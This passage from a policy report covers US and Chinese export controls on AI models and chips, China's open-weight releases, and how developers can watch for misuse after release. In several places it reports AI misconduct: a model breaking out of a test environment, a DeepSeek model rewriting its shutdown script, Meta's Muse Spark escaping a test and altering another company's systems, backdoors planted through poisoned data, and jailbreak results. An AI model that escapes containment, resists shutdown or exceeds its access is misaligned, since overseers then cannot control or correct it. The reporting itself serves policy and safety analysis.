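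Commerce's best reply to its critics is that if a foreign company can train a good model on Fable's answers, a method called distillation, then selling it those answers comes close to giving it the technology. Harvard Law Review's essay compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can laboriously work backwards from object code to source code, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because distillation is now routine. Even so, a distilled model is a different model that imitates some of Fable's abilities, and the test in the regulation is whether the developer released its own technology. On the current wording, the critics have the better argument.

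The letter had other weaknesses. Lutnick relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner, so a Canadian lawyer needed a licence just as a Chinese officer did. He also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Under the 2018 act, technology means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any such item. The firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

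Some of Anthropic's possible defences are weak too. The law review essay suggests that Anthropic could claim the publication exemption because Fable was widely available. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that users never receive the model, because if access does not release Fable's technology, wide access has not published it.

A different theory treats each answer as the export. A model might tell a foreign user how to make a controlled radar part, and that answer could be controlled technology even if the model is not. Just Security argues that leading models can probably already produce information covered by the EAR or by the State Department's military rules, which were written for known parties exchanging fixed documents. Under this theory, the help that Claude gave a PLA-linked researcher with radar-jamming software might have needed a licence. The theory would not justify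 the June letter, which restricted whole models, but it gives providers a reason to filter answers about weapons, separate from any limits on who may have an account.

Commerce withdrew the directive a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so the court had little left to block. The main question remains open, and a developer can't count on a court to settle it in time. Anthropic lost both models within hours, and a later ruling in its favour would not have prevented that.

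Developers also cannot predict which model the next letter will cover. CAISI tests new models before release, but the government has not published a standard that links test results to restrictions, as Tech Policy Press observes. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the June directive a "standardless export letter". An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on new models, and both sides used the June episode to work out a process for later releases. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models above a stated technical threshold in a temporary category that it keeps for new technologies. This would be more predictable because developers could see the threshold in advance.

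Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that cutting off foreign users harms the United States more than it protects it, and that the directive taught foreign governments and businesses not to depend on American models. They note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available without borders. Z.ai must have finished the model before the directive, so the directive can explain the advertising but not the release. Their point about staff is stronger. Up to 70% of technical employees at the leading American laboratories were born abroad, and although many are now citizens or permanent residents, a ban on foreign nationals would still deny some engineers access to the models they built.

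### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The newest major measure controls the computers that train and run models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could often rent the same chips in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power was a service the EAR did not cover, because the provider did not send the customer any hardware, software or technology.

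Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

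BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An Nvidia H100 carries out about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, and the rule's threshold is 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

TechCrunch reached the same figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS counts all the chips in a single data centre or in several that operate as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between linked buildings.

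The threshold matters much more for training a model than for running one. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s and together have a TPP of about 33 million. On 750 chips, that training would take five months instead of two, and a larger model would take proportionately longer. But the same 750 chips could run about 20 copies of Kimi K3, each of which needs at least 35 chips. A Chinese company can therefore rent plenty of American computing power to run a published model without anyone needing a licence.

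The rule does not cover published models. The licence requirement applies to chips, servers, and related software and technology, and BIS counts the computing power that restricted companies receive. A Chinese firm that downloads an American model and runs it on its own computers receives no American chips and buys no service from a data centre abroad. BIS could have kept its control on model weights as well, but removed it in the same document.

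A company that sells hosted access should still read the rule closely. According to Holland & Knight, BIS wrote in its explanation that the requirement can apply when a data centre's customer is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, and D:5 is the embargoed group. An American developer that rented a large cluster in Malaysia and sold model access to Chinese businesses could create a legal problem for the data centre's owner and for whoever supplied its chips. Developers that already refuse Chinese customers face less risk, though resellers may be buying on those customers' behalf.

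Companies that rank products or posts for online shops and social media can keep renting above the threshold if the exporter reports the arrangement. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

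BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, but the bill has not become law, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS now says some of these rentals were already illegal. A 2023 rule restricted chip exports "for an entity" based in China, and BIS reads this to include chips in other countries when a Chinese company is their main remote user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this reading, saying it surprised an industry that had built data centres on the opposite understanding. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the new rule.

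### What controls can do after publication

The chip rule is one control that still works once weights are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at chokepoints, where the user still depends on a supplier that the government can reach. For a published model, the clearest chokepoint is computing power, and another is skilled help from American engineers.

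Controls on computing power are better at slowing a rival's next generation of models than at stopping it from using a model it has already downloaded. A company that trains large models on rented chips depends heavily on its supplier, but an intelligence unit with 35 chips of its own can run K3 indefinitely, and smaller models need only one or two chips.

The remaining alternative is to stop publication. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it relies on.

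Under American law, a ban on publishing weights would need to define which models it covered, probably by tests of their abilities or the computing power used in training. BIS would have to narrow the publication exemption or get new authority from Congress, and defend the change against free-speech claims. The ban would be easiest to enforce against American developers, which have offices and assets in the country. It would be hard to enforce against copies already on file-sharing networks, and nearly impossible against foreign developers. It would also push countries that want to run AI themselves towards Chinese models. Whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States is a separate debate.

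A narrower export control would let developers share weights with customers whose identity they had checked. Just Security objects that such checks destroy what makes a model open and do little about misuse inside the United States. The objection is correct, but a developer may not want a model with unusually strong hacking skills to be open. For an ordinary model, which a rival can replace within months, the checks would burden honest users more than they would hinder the rival.

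The ENFORCE Act is the closest Congress has come to controlling AI models directly. It would have given Commerce explicit power to restrict exports of AI systems that threaten national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in May 2024, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. If it had passed, Commerce could have relied on a law written for AI in the argument over the June directive.

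### Marlowe's lawyers

Marlowe Labs, the fictional developer of the coding model Heron, left its export questions to its lawyers, who review the plan one release at a time. One of the six controller manufacturers, a German firm, has asked to run Heron on its own servers.

| Release | Position in December 2026 | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Heron Mini's weights, for anyone to download | Published, so outside the EAR | Put no limits on passing the file on |
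| Filtered Heron, hosted | Not an export under BIS's older opinions, but Commerce treated hosted access as one in June | Record customers' nationality and location before launch |
| Unfiltered Heron, hosted, for allied emergency teams | The same, with a higher risk of a letter | Brief Commerce first and keep a list of every user |
| Heron's weights, sent to the German manufacturer | Probably an export of technology, with no category for weights | Offer hosted access instead, or check the hacking-tool categories |

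The lawyers worry most about the copy of Heron that Marlowe's engineers trained for two weeks to attack controllers. That copy is much more likely than the original to count as specially designed for intrusion, and a Brazilian engineer on the test team has been working with it. The lawyers ask Marlowe to restrict access to the file until they know whether she needs a licence.

Marlowe loses some customers by following the advice about nationality, because they do not want to send in passports. The sales team asks whether the checks are worth doing for a letter that may never come. The lawyers point out that Anthropic had to cut off its American customers because it could not separate them from the others. If Marlowe can separate its customers, it would still lose the German manufacturer and the allied teams after a letter, but American water companies could keep using Heron.

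## How China weighs the risks of its own open releases

Chinese laboratories publish most of the strongest open models, so Chinese officials face the same questions as American reviewers, with the United States as the rival. Because the best American models are more capable, the risks to China from its own releases are mostly commercial or come from criminals and smaller states that could not build such models themselves.

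### What China gains

Publishing weights suits companies that are short of chips, because people who download a model run it on their own computers, which leaves the company more chips to train the next one. The technology-policy researcher Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 showed start-ups how open release attracts investors and staff. The government benefits too. Foreign developers who like Qwen may buy Alibaba's cloud services, and cheap open models threaten American companies that charge high prices for access. However, the laboratories lose revenue by releasing their models openly, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

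Every measure of foreign use of Chinese models is biased. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) puts the Chinese share of "global AI workloads" at 1% in late 2024 and 30% a year later. Those numbers closely match a study of OpenRouter, whose customers are developers looking for good prices, so "global" is too strong. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) puts the Chinese share on OpenRouter at close to 60% by early August 2026, nearly three times the January level, and it has risen further since. Fedasiuk also gives 700 million downloads for Qwen, but one automated system can download the same file thousands of times.

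The most careful count of model use comes from scientific papers. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles published up to June 2026 and found about 157,000 whose researchers had used language models, not just mentioned them. It looked separately at papers that used only one family of models, because a paper comparing many models will include the popular ones anyway. In the first half of 2026, 22% of the one-family papers used Qwen, 8.6% used Meta's Llama and 3% used DeepSeek. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in the first half of 2026.

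Much of this growth happened inside China. After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of papers with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Researchers in the second group used other countries' open models twice as often as Chinese ones, in 18.5% of papers. The software that distinguished using a model from mentioning it was right about 89% of the time, accurate enough for a gap this wide. Outside China, then, scientists who use an open model still mostly choose a non-Chinese one, at least in work that relies on a single model family.

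Some governments without a leading laboratory of their own have backed models built on Chinese ones. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, launched Japan's largest model in March 2026 with money from Geniac, the government's AI programme. Outsiders read the model's configuration files and found that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Abeja, another company that Geniac funds, built its model on Qwen, as did the makers of Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen two days after the American directive on Fable in June. Lawfare treats the timing as a response to the directive, though the city must have begun the work earlier.

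These cases give China less political influence than the list suggests. Most people who use Rakuten's model will not know that it is based on a model from Hangzhou, so it earns China little goodwill. China's influence is over the developers, who have fitted their data and software to a Chinese model and will probably want its successor.

### What China gives away

American companies profit from Chinese releases, as Anysphere did when it built on Kimi K2.5. Anyone who downloads the weights can also study the model's design, although developers usually keep the training data and code private.

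China has seen technology exports help foreign competitors before. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, describes how Chinese solar companies sent technology and production lines abroad and later had to compete with firms they had helped to create. The comparison fits AI only partly, because the solar companies led their industry, while Chinese AI laboratories are behind the American ones, which have less to learn from them.

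Criminals inside China are a likelier and more immediate source of harm to the country than rival states. CrowdStrike found that hackers have already used a DeepSeek model in 14 countries, but nobody has publicly identified a state that used a Chinese open model against China, perhaps because the states best able to attack China have better models. The Chinese-speaking hackers whom Anthropic caught using Claude attacked victims in China, and no provider could have banned them if they had used a downloaded model.

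### The release of Kimi K3

Around 8 July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as forbidding publication, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Moonshot, which was not among the companies Reuters named, released Kimi K3 on 16 July.

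Within a day, K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that visitors see), becoming the first Chinese model to lead it. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best closed American model and six ahead of GLM-5.2. This score is not comparable with the ones from November because Artificial Analysis has since changed its tests.

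The delay between K3's launch and the publication of its weights gave the Chinese government, as well as the British and American testers, time to examine the model. Moonshot, a Beijing company, is unlikely to have published the weights if Chinese officials had objected. Ding and Anderson report that K3 broke out of one of AISI's test environments.

The release drew an American threat of sanctions and export restrictions. On 22 July, the day Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may supply only with a licence.

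### Xi's speech, a new organisation and new standards

President Xi Jinping qualified his support for open source when he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after K3's release. He called the moment a rare chance to encourage open source, but he also called for "security and controllability" and ended by urging better measures against loss of control. The phrase that translators render as "open source and openness" is a slogan broader than any decision about weights. Webster traces it to a 2017 government plan, written before anyone had built a modern language model. Many foreign observers therefore misread the speech when they concluded that China had committed itself to open weights, as did Homeland Security Newswire when it described Xi's support as unconditional.

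The day before the speech, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. In October the Commerce Ministry promised to make technology exports easier for its members when they share technology or train each other's staff. Membership will be worth more if the controls on other countries become strict. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the ministry's answers to reporters in full.

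China's standards body has also begun to draft rules for how developers release open models and reuse each other's. In early November an official at the planning ministry said China was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. Testing will be the most difficult part. CNAS warns that officials who cannot reliably measure dangerous abilities may set the safety threshold in the wrong place, and an open model that passes a flawed test can spread widely.

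### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest solar power and biomedicine. Officials began work on the list in the first half of the year, before K3 existed, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), which relays a Chinese state media account.

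The catalogue separates prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, from restricted ones, which need a licence. For large models, ChinaTalk explains, the restriction would cover the weights, the source code, the architecture and the methods that make training and running cheaper. It would apply to a model that meets any one of these tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it;
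- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a public measure such as performance, safety, volume of use or training efficiency.

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest training runs came to about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the limit. Size is a better test for Chinese laboratories because they save computing power by activating only part of a model at each step. A common rule of thumb for the cost of training is

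calculations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. Training with all its weights active would have taken about 18 times as many. A limit based only on training calculations would therefore miss large models that took relatively few calculations to train.

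Four Chinese models exceeded 2 trillion weights in October, including K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory could stay just below the limit on purpose. It might still fall under the top-ten test. That test is much vaguer, since organisations rank models differently and a small model could qualify on popularity alone.

A model's training data can also make it subject to export controls. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), explains that the draft would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence. A developer could avoid the licence if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training material and it met other safety conditions, or if the important data were lawfully public.

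The draft would also ban the export of AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that help people find software flaws would need a licence instead of facing a ban, because defenders use them too. A general model such as K3 can do some of both, so its developer would have to work out which rule applies.

How a laboratory reaches foreign users matters as much as what the model can do:

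| What the laboratory does with a restricted model | Since 16 October | If the draft becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not among the listed cases for registration | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights | Registers first, as two laboratories have done | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Unclear | Automatic licence possible |
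| Gives a foreign customer the weights | Registers first | Licence |
| Sells itself to a foreign owner | Registers first | Licence |

The controls would not cover technology that is already public. According to ChinaTalk, this gives laboratories a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect.

The American and Chinese governments have each tried to control the form of release that their own laboratories favour. American regulations exempt weights that anyone can download, and in June the Commerce Department restricted access to hosted models. The Chinese draft covers weights but not hosted access. It makes selling access the simplest way for Chinese laboratories to reach foreign customers, and so may in time push those laboratories towards the American business model.

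The public comment period closed on 15 November. Five days later, the law firm Akin reported in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the government had still not decided which technologies it would control or which activities companies must register.

### Will the government restrict open releases?

In August, two months before the draft appeared, Webster argued that officials had not decided. The government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, so he inferred that it had found DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 acceptable. He doubted that fear of dissidents would change its mind. Laboratories train political limits into the weights, dissidents would need expensive computers to run the strongest models, and the state can trace people who try to reach a large audience. He thought a cyber threat to Chinese interests was a more plausible reason for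 the government to change its mind.

His inference about K3 is weaker than it looked in August, because the Commerce Ministry was already preparing controls. Officials may have let K3 through because they had no suitable rule yet. Other analysts expected a change sooner. CNAS argued in July that openness and security would become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approached the best American ones. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post's Xinmei Shen (2026) that China might decide, as the United States had with Mythos, that some models were too dangerous to release.

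Since the draft appeared, debate has centered on its motive. The Commerce Ministry describes the revision as routine and aimed at no country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura disagrees in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), noting that the list covers industries in which China increasingly has the advantage. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia sees the revision as a response to Western rules on technological sovereignty, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). If officials mainly fear cyberattacks, reviewers should expect them to hold back models with strong hacking skills and release others, but if they mainly want to protect an industry, they will hold back the best models.

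Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS treats the draft as a possible shift away from open weights. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks the government is showing that it can stop open releases but is not stopping them now. Events so far support her view. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and completed open releases by 22 October, according to the state-media account, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. People's Daily called that model the largest open one in the world, so it must be well over the 2-trillion limit.

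These releases show only that the temporary system works when officials have no objection. An automatic licence still requires an application, and the ministry could later tighten approval for a particular kind of model. The first open Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would be a much better test of what officials will allow.

The laboratories have begun to take precautions on their own. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before publishing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. Reducing an ability is more useful than training a model to refuse, because users can quickly remove refusals. A skilled team could still restore some of the ability with further training. Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, so the October draft did not prompt its caution.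 Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed, possibly for commercial reasons.

### The American debate about using Chinese models

American officials disagree about whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States. Bessent and Kratsios reportedly want a harder line, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is more willing to keep the models available. Rogin and Frankel note that Bessent has to consider financial markets as well as security, because AI companies account for so much of the American stock market. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, opposes a ban and wants a federal agency to test all models, wherever they come from. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the danger is that the models are Chinese and considers openness the wrong target.

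The evidence is strongest on weak safeguards. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Weak safeguards mostly endanger the people a misuser attacks, but they also matter to companies whose customers could manipulate their chatbots.

There is also evidence of political bias in DeepSeek's models. In the same 2025 evaluation, CAISI reported that they repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. CrowdStrike also found in 2025 that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a request mentioned a subject sensitive in China, such as Tibet. Its researchers thought this was probably a side effect of political training rather than sabotage. CAISI belongs to the US government and CrowdStrike sells security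 software, so both have an interest in the findings, and neither tested the models available in late 2026.

Hidden sabotage is the worry with the least evidence. Researchers from Anthropic and AISI showed that 250 poisoned documents in the training data could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, in a model with 13 billion weights. The result applies to models from any country. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese laboratory deliberately planted one, though Cohere's claim that an Alibaba model tried to send a file to Beijing will sustain the suspicion. Testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to find a backdoor, so a clean test does not prove that a model has none.

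Opponents of Chinese open models often overlook that data collection is a risk of hosted access, not of downloaded weights. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and a developer who uses DeepSeek's own API may send the company up to 100,000 words of code and documents in one request.

Virginia, Texas and New York have barred DeepSeek from state-government devices, and bills in Congress would extend such bans to federal agencies. Fedasiuk opposes a general ban because people can download the model files from dozens of sites and have built thousands of other models on them. He would require any model on an American cloud service to meet minimum scores on safety tests, and would stop federal contractors from using models that process data in China. The contractor rule deals directly with data collection. The minimum scores would protect less, because a customer who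 can modify the weights can remove the safeguards after the model passes the tests.

By early August the White House had not published a strategy for Chinese models, and in December Amazon was still selling access to them. American companies can therefore use Chinese open models, but they now depend on decisions by both the US and Chinese governments. Indian firms face the same uncertainty, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A company can keep running weights it has already downloaded, so the practical precaution is to save a copy and check that its product also works with a model from another country.

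## Watching for use against the releaser and responding to it

A developer cannot recall published weights or the answers a hosted model has already given, but it can still find out how rivals use its work, limit some of the damage and make better decisions about later releases. It should decide before a release what to look for and how to respond, because people who have just launched a product have strong reasons to explain away bad news.

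### Assuming that the release went wrong

In a premortem, a team assumes before a project starts that it has already failed, and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise in a 2007 article. For a model release it could run like this:

1. The leader explains the release plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed badly and gives a date and a victim. For example, in December 2028 a rival's hackers used the model to shut down a port in the developer's own country.
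3. Everyone writes down, alone, every cause they can think of, including the ones they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. People take turns reading out one cause each, starting with the project manager, until nobody has any left.
5. The manager changes the plan to deal with the causes.

Writing alone helps quiet people raise awkward points. In one military project that Klein describes, a team member who had not spoken before pointed out that the software would run poorly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

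Researchers have run few experiments on premortems, and Collins finds in *The premortem* that Klein overstated the result of one. Klein wrote that people who imagine that an event has already happened get 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but the researchers he cited had counted the reasons without judging their quality. In a 2010 experiment, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did.

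The best evidence for release reviewers comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a fuse that works near its target as well as on contact. A panel scored the answers blind. Teams that ran a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that had come up in the real project behind the exercise. But the experiment had only about 20 teams, each with four to six people.

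In studies with 2,345 participants, Gandhi (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but led people to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck. An AI laboratory might therefore list many outside causes, such as skilled foreign engineers and careless hospitals, but leave out a test that it skipped. The leader can ask for at least as many of the laboratory's own mistakes as outside causes, though nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

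For each cause, the team should also ask what an outsider would have noticed first. The answers become the list of things to watch. Klein (2007) claims that the exercise makes a team quicker to notice early signs of trouble.

### Forecasts that someone can score

A premortem identifies possible causes of failure but not how likely they are, so reviewers should also write forecasts. Each forecast needs an event, a date and a way for an outsider to determine whether it came true. "By 31 December 2027, a PLA procurement notice will name our model" meets these requirements, while "Rivals will misuse the model" is undated and too vague to check. Reviewers each write down a probability independently, compare their reasons, and may then revise their estimates before someone files them.

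When the date arrives, the group can calculate a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score, where lower is better, works poorly for rare events. Suppose one of ten forecast events happens. A reviewer who gave each event a 10% chance scores 0.09, and one who gave each 0% scores 0.10, so the score barely separates a careful reviewer from a complacent one. Reviewers should therefore still forecast the disaster itself, but make most of their forecasts about common early steps, such as a stranger publishing a modified version.

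The evidence that practice improves forecasts is stronger than the evidence for premortems. From 2011 to 2015 the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Psychologists led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers gave a randomly chosen group about an hour of training in probability, and that group's Brier scores were roughly 10% better than those of untrained volunteers. Volunteers who worked in teams also did better than those who worked alone. However, most of the tournament's questions had public answers within a year, while questions about a rival's secret use of a model may never have them.

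### Signals and where to find them

A signal is an observation that gives some evidence of use against the releaser. Most signals work less well for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and one does not work for open-weight models at all.

| Signal | Where to look | What it misses when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative models | Hugging Face and similar sites | Every version that its maker keeps private |
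| Military papers, patents and tenders | The rival's journals, patent office and procurement sites | Secret work, and countries that publish little |
| Threat-intelligence reports | Security companies and national emergency teams | Most models that attackers run on their own computers |
| Companies that host the model | Licence agreements and usage figures from gateways such as OpenRouter | Armies and spies that run their own copy |
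| Account patterns | The provider's own records | Everything, because users never contact the provider |

Derivative models are the easiest to find. Outsiders noticed within a day of Rakuten uploading Rakuten AI 3.0 that its configuration file named DeepSeek V3 as the model type, according to the Taiwanese technology blog KOCPC. Rakuten had described the model as "leveraging the best from the open-source community". It lists the model with the same numbers of total and active weights as V3.

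A configuration file shows a model's design but not where its weights came from. Yi-34B, for example, used Llama's design, but 01.AI had trained its own weights. Testers can check whether one model was derived from another by comparing their weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative stays close to its parent, while the weights of models that different teams trained from scratch have almost nothing in common. The comparison is reliable for published models, but a rival army has no reason to publish its version.

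Research papers and procurement tenders reveal military interest in a model, but they appear late. The ChatBIT paper came out 16 months after its base model. Open models now trail closed ones by much less than that, so by the time a paper appears, the rival could usually have had a substitute without the release. Reviewers will therefore find these documents more useful for assessing the next release than the last one.

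Threat-intelligence reports identify the model mostly when the attackers were careless or did not mind revealing it. Ukrainian investigators could link the LAMEHUG malware to Qwen because it sent its requests to a hosted copy of the model. If the hackers had run Qwen on their own server, the investigators would probably have seen only the server's address.

A licence can give a developer a little information about who uses a model after its release. Under Kimi K3's terms, a company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Moonshot therefore learns which large businesses host K3, but it will not learn about use by a foreign intelligence service this way, because the service will not apply for an agreement.

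### Setting thresholds and responses in advance

A threshold is the value of a signal at which the releaser has agreed to act. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published thresholds for deciding whether to release a model, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. Its policy compares each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, since a model with average scores overall may lead in one of them.

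If a model is weaker than the best open one in an area, DeepSeek may publish the weights after its standard checks. If the model matches or beats the best open one, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to its red lines, reduce the risks, test the model without the filters that protect the hosted version, and get approval from an ethics committee. If the model matches the leading closed ones, DeepSeek may publish the weights only after a written analysis finds a sufficient margin below the red lines. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), DeepSeek will not release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable.

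Testing without filters is the most useful part of DeepSeek's policy, because people who download the weights get the unfiltered model. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, the safety organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

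The thresholds are less firm than they look. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers and does not promise to publish its full analyses of the strongest models. The comparison point also changes with every strong open release. None of the four areas covers a foreign army's use of a model for logistics or intelligence analysis.

After release, a threshold for action has to be based on something the developer can observe and have a set response and deadline. The developer has four possible responses, and each works differently once the weights are public.

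**Restricting access.** A hosted provider can restrict access within hours, but a developer that has published the weights can only ask the sites and cloud companies that carry the model to remove it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that governments could force these sites and companies to remove a dangerous model, and that ordinary companies would then stop using it. He also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop legitimate American users while bad actors abroad simply downloaded the file. Peng is right about states, since a state that saved the file on the first day would still have it. MacCarthy's argument is stronger for small-time criminals. The police takedowns of Cobalt Strike servers also suggest that restrictions can reduce use, because illegal copies became rarer even though they still worked.

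Warning defenders is the most valuable response to problems with published weights because it doesn't require control over the model. The developer can use its own model to look for vulnerabilities in the software at risk and report them to the software's makers. Anthropic's experience with open-source maintainers suggests that the developer should also pay for help with the repairs.

Other laboratories need to know when a company bans an account, because the account's owner will probably try them next. They can also check whether their own models help with the same attack. Governments that receive the findings can warn targets the company has no contact with, including those in other countries.

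**Delaying the next release.** A delay limits rivals' further gains, but only until they have a substitute. Trouble with a hosted model can justify a delay. Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test that the testing company had set up wrongly, and it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August 2026 and, as MacCarthy notes, was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. A developer in that position should withhold the new weights until it can explain the incident.

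### The American monitoring scheme of 2024

The US government once had a plan for doing this nationally. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models, and in July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government monitor them but not yet restrict them. For each risk, officials would keep at least one indicator, a threshold for it and a list of possible responses. They would collect evidence, compare it with the thresholds and then act. They would also track the lag between closed and open models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", because restrictions work best before an open model gains a new ability.

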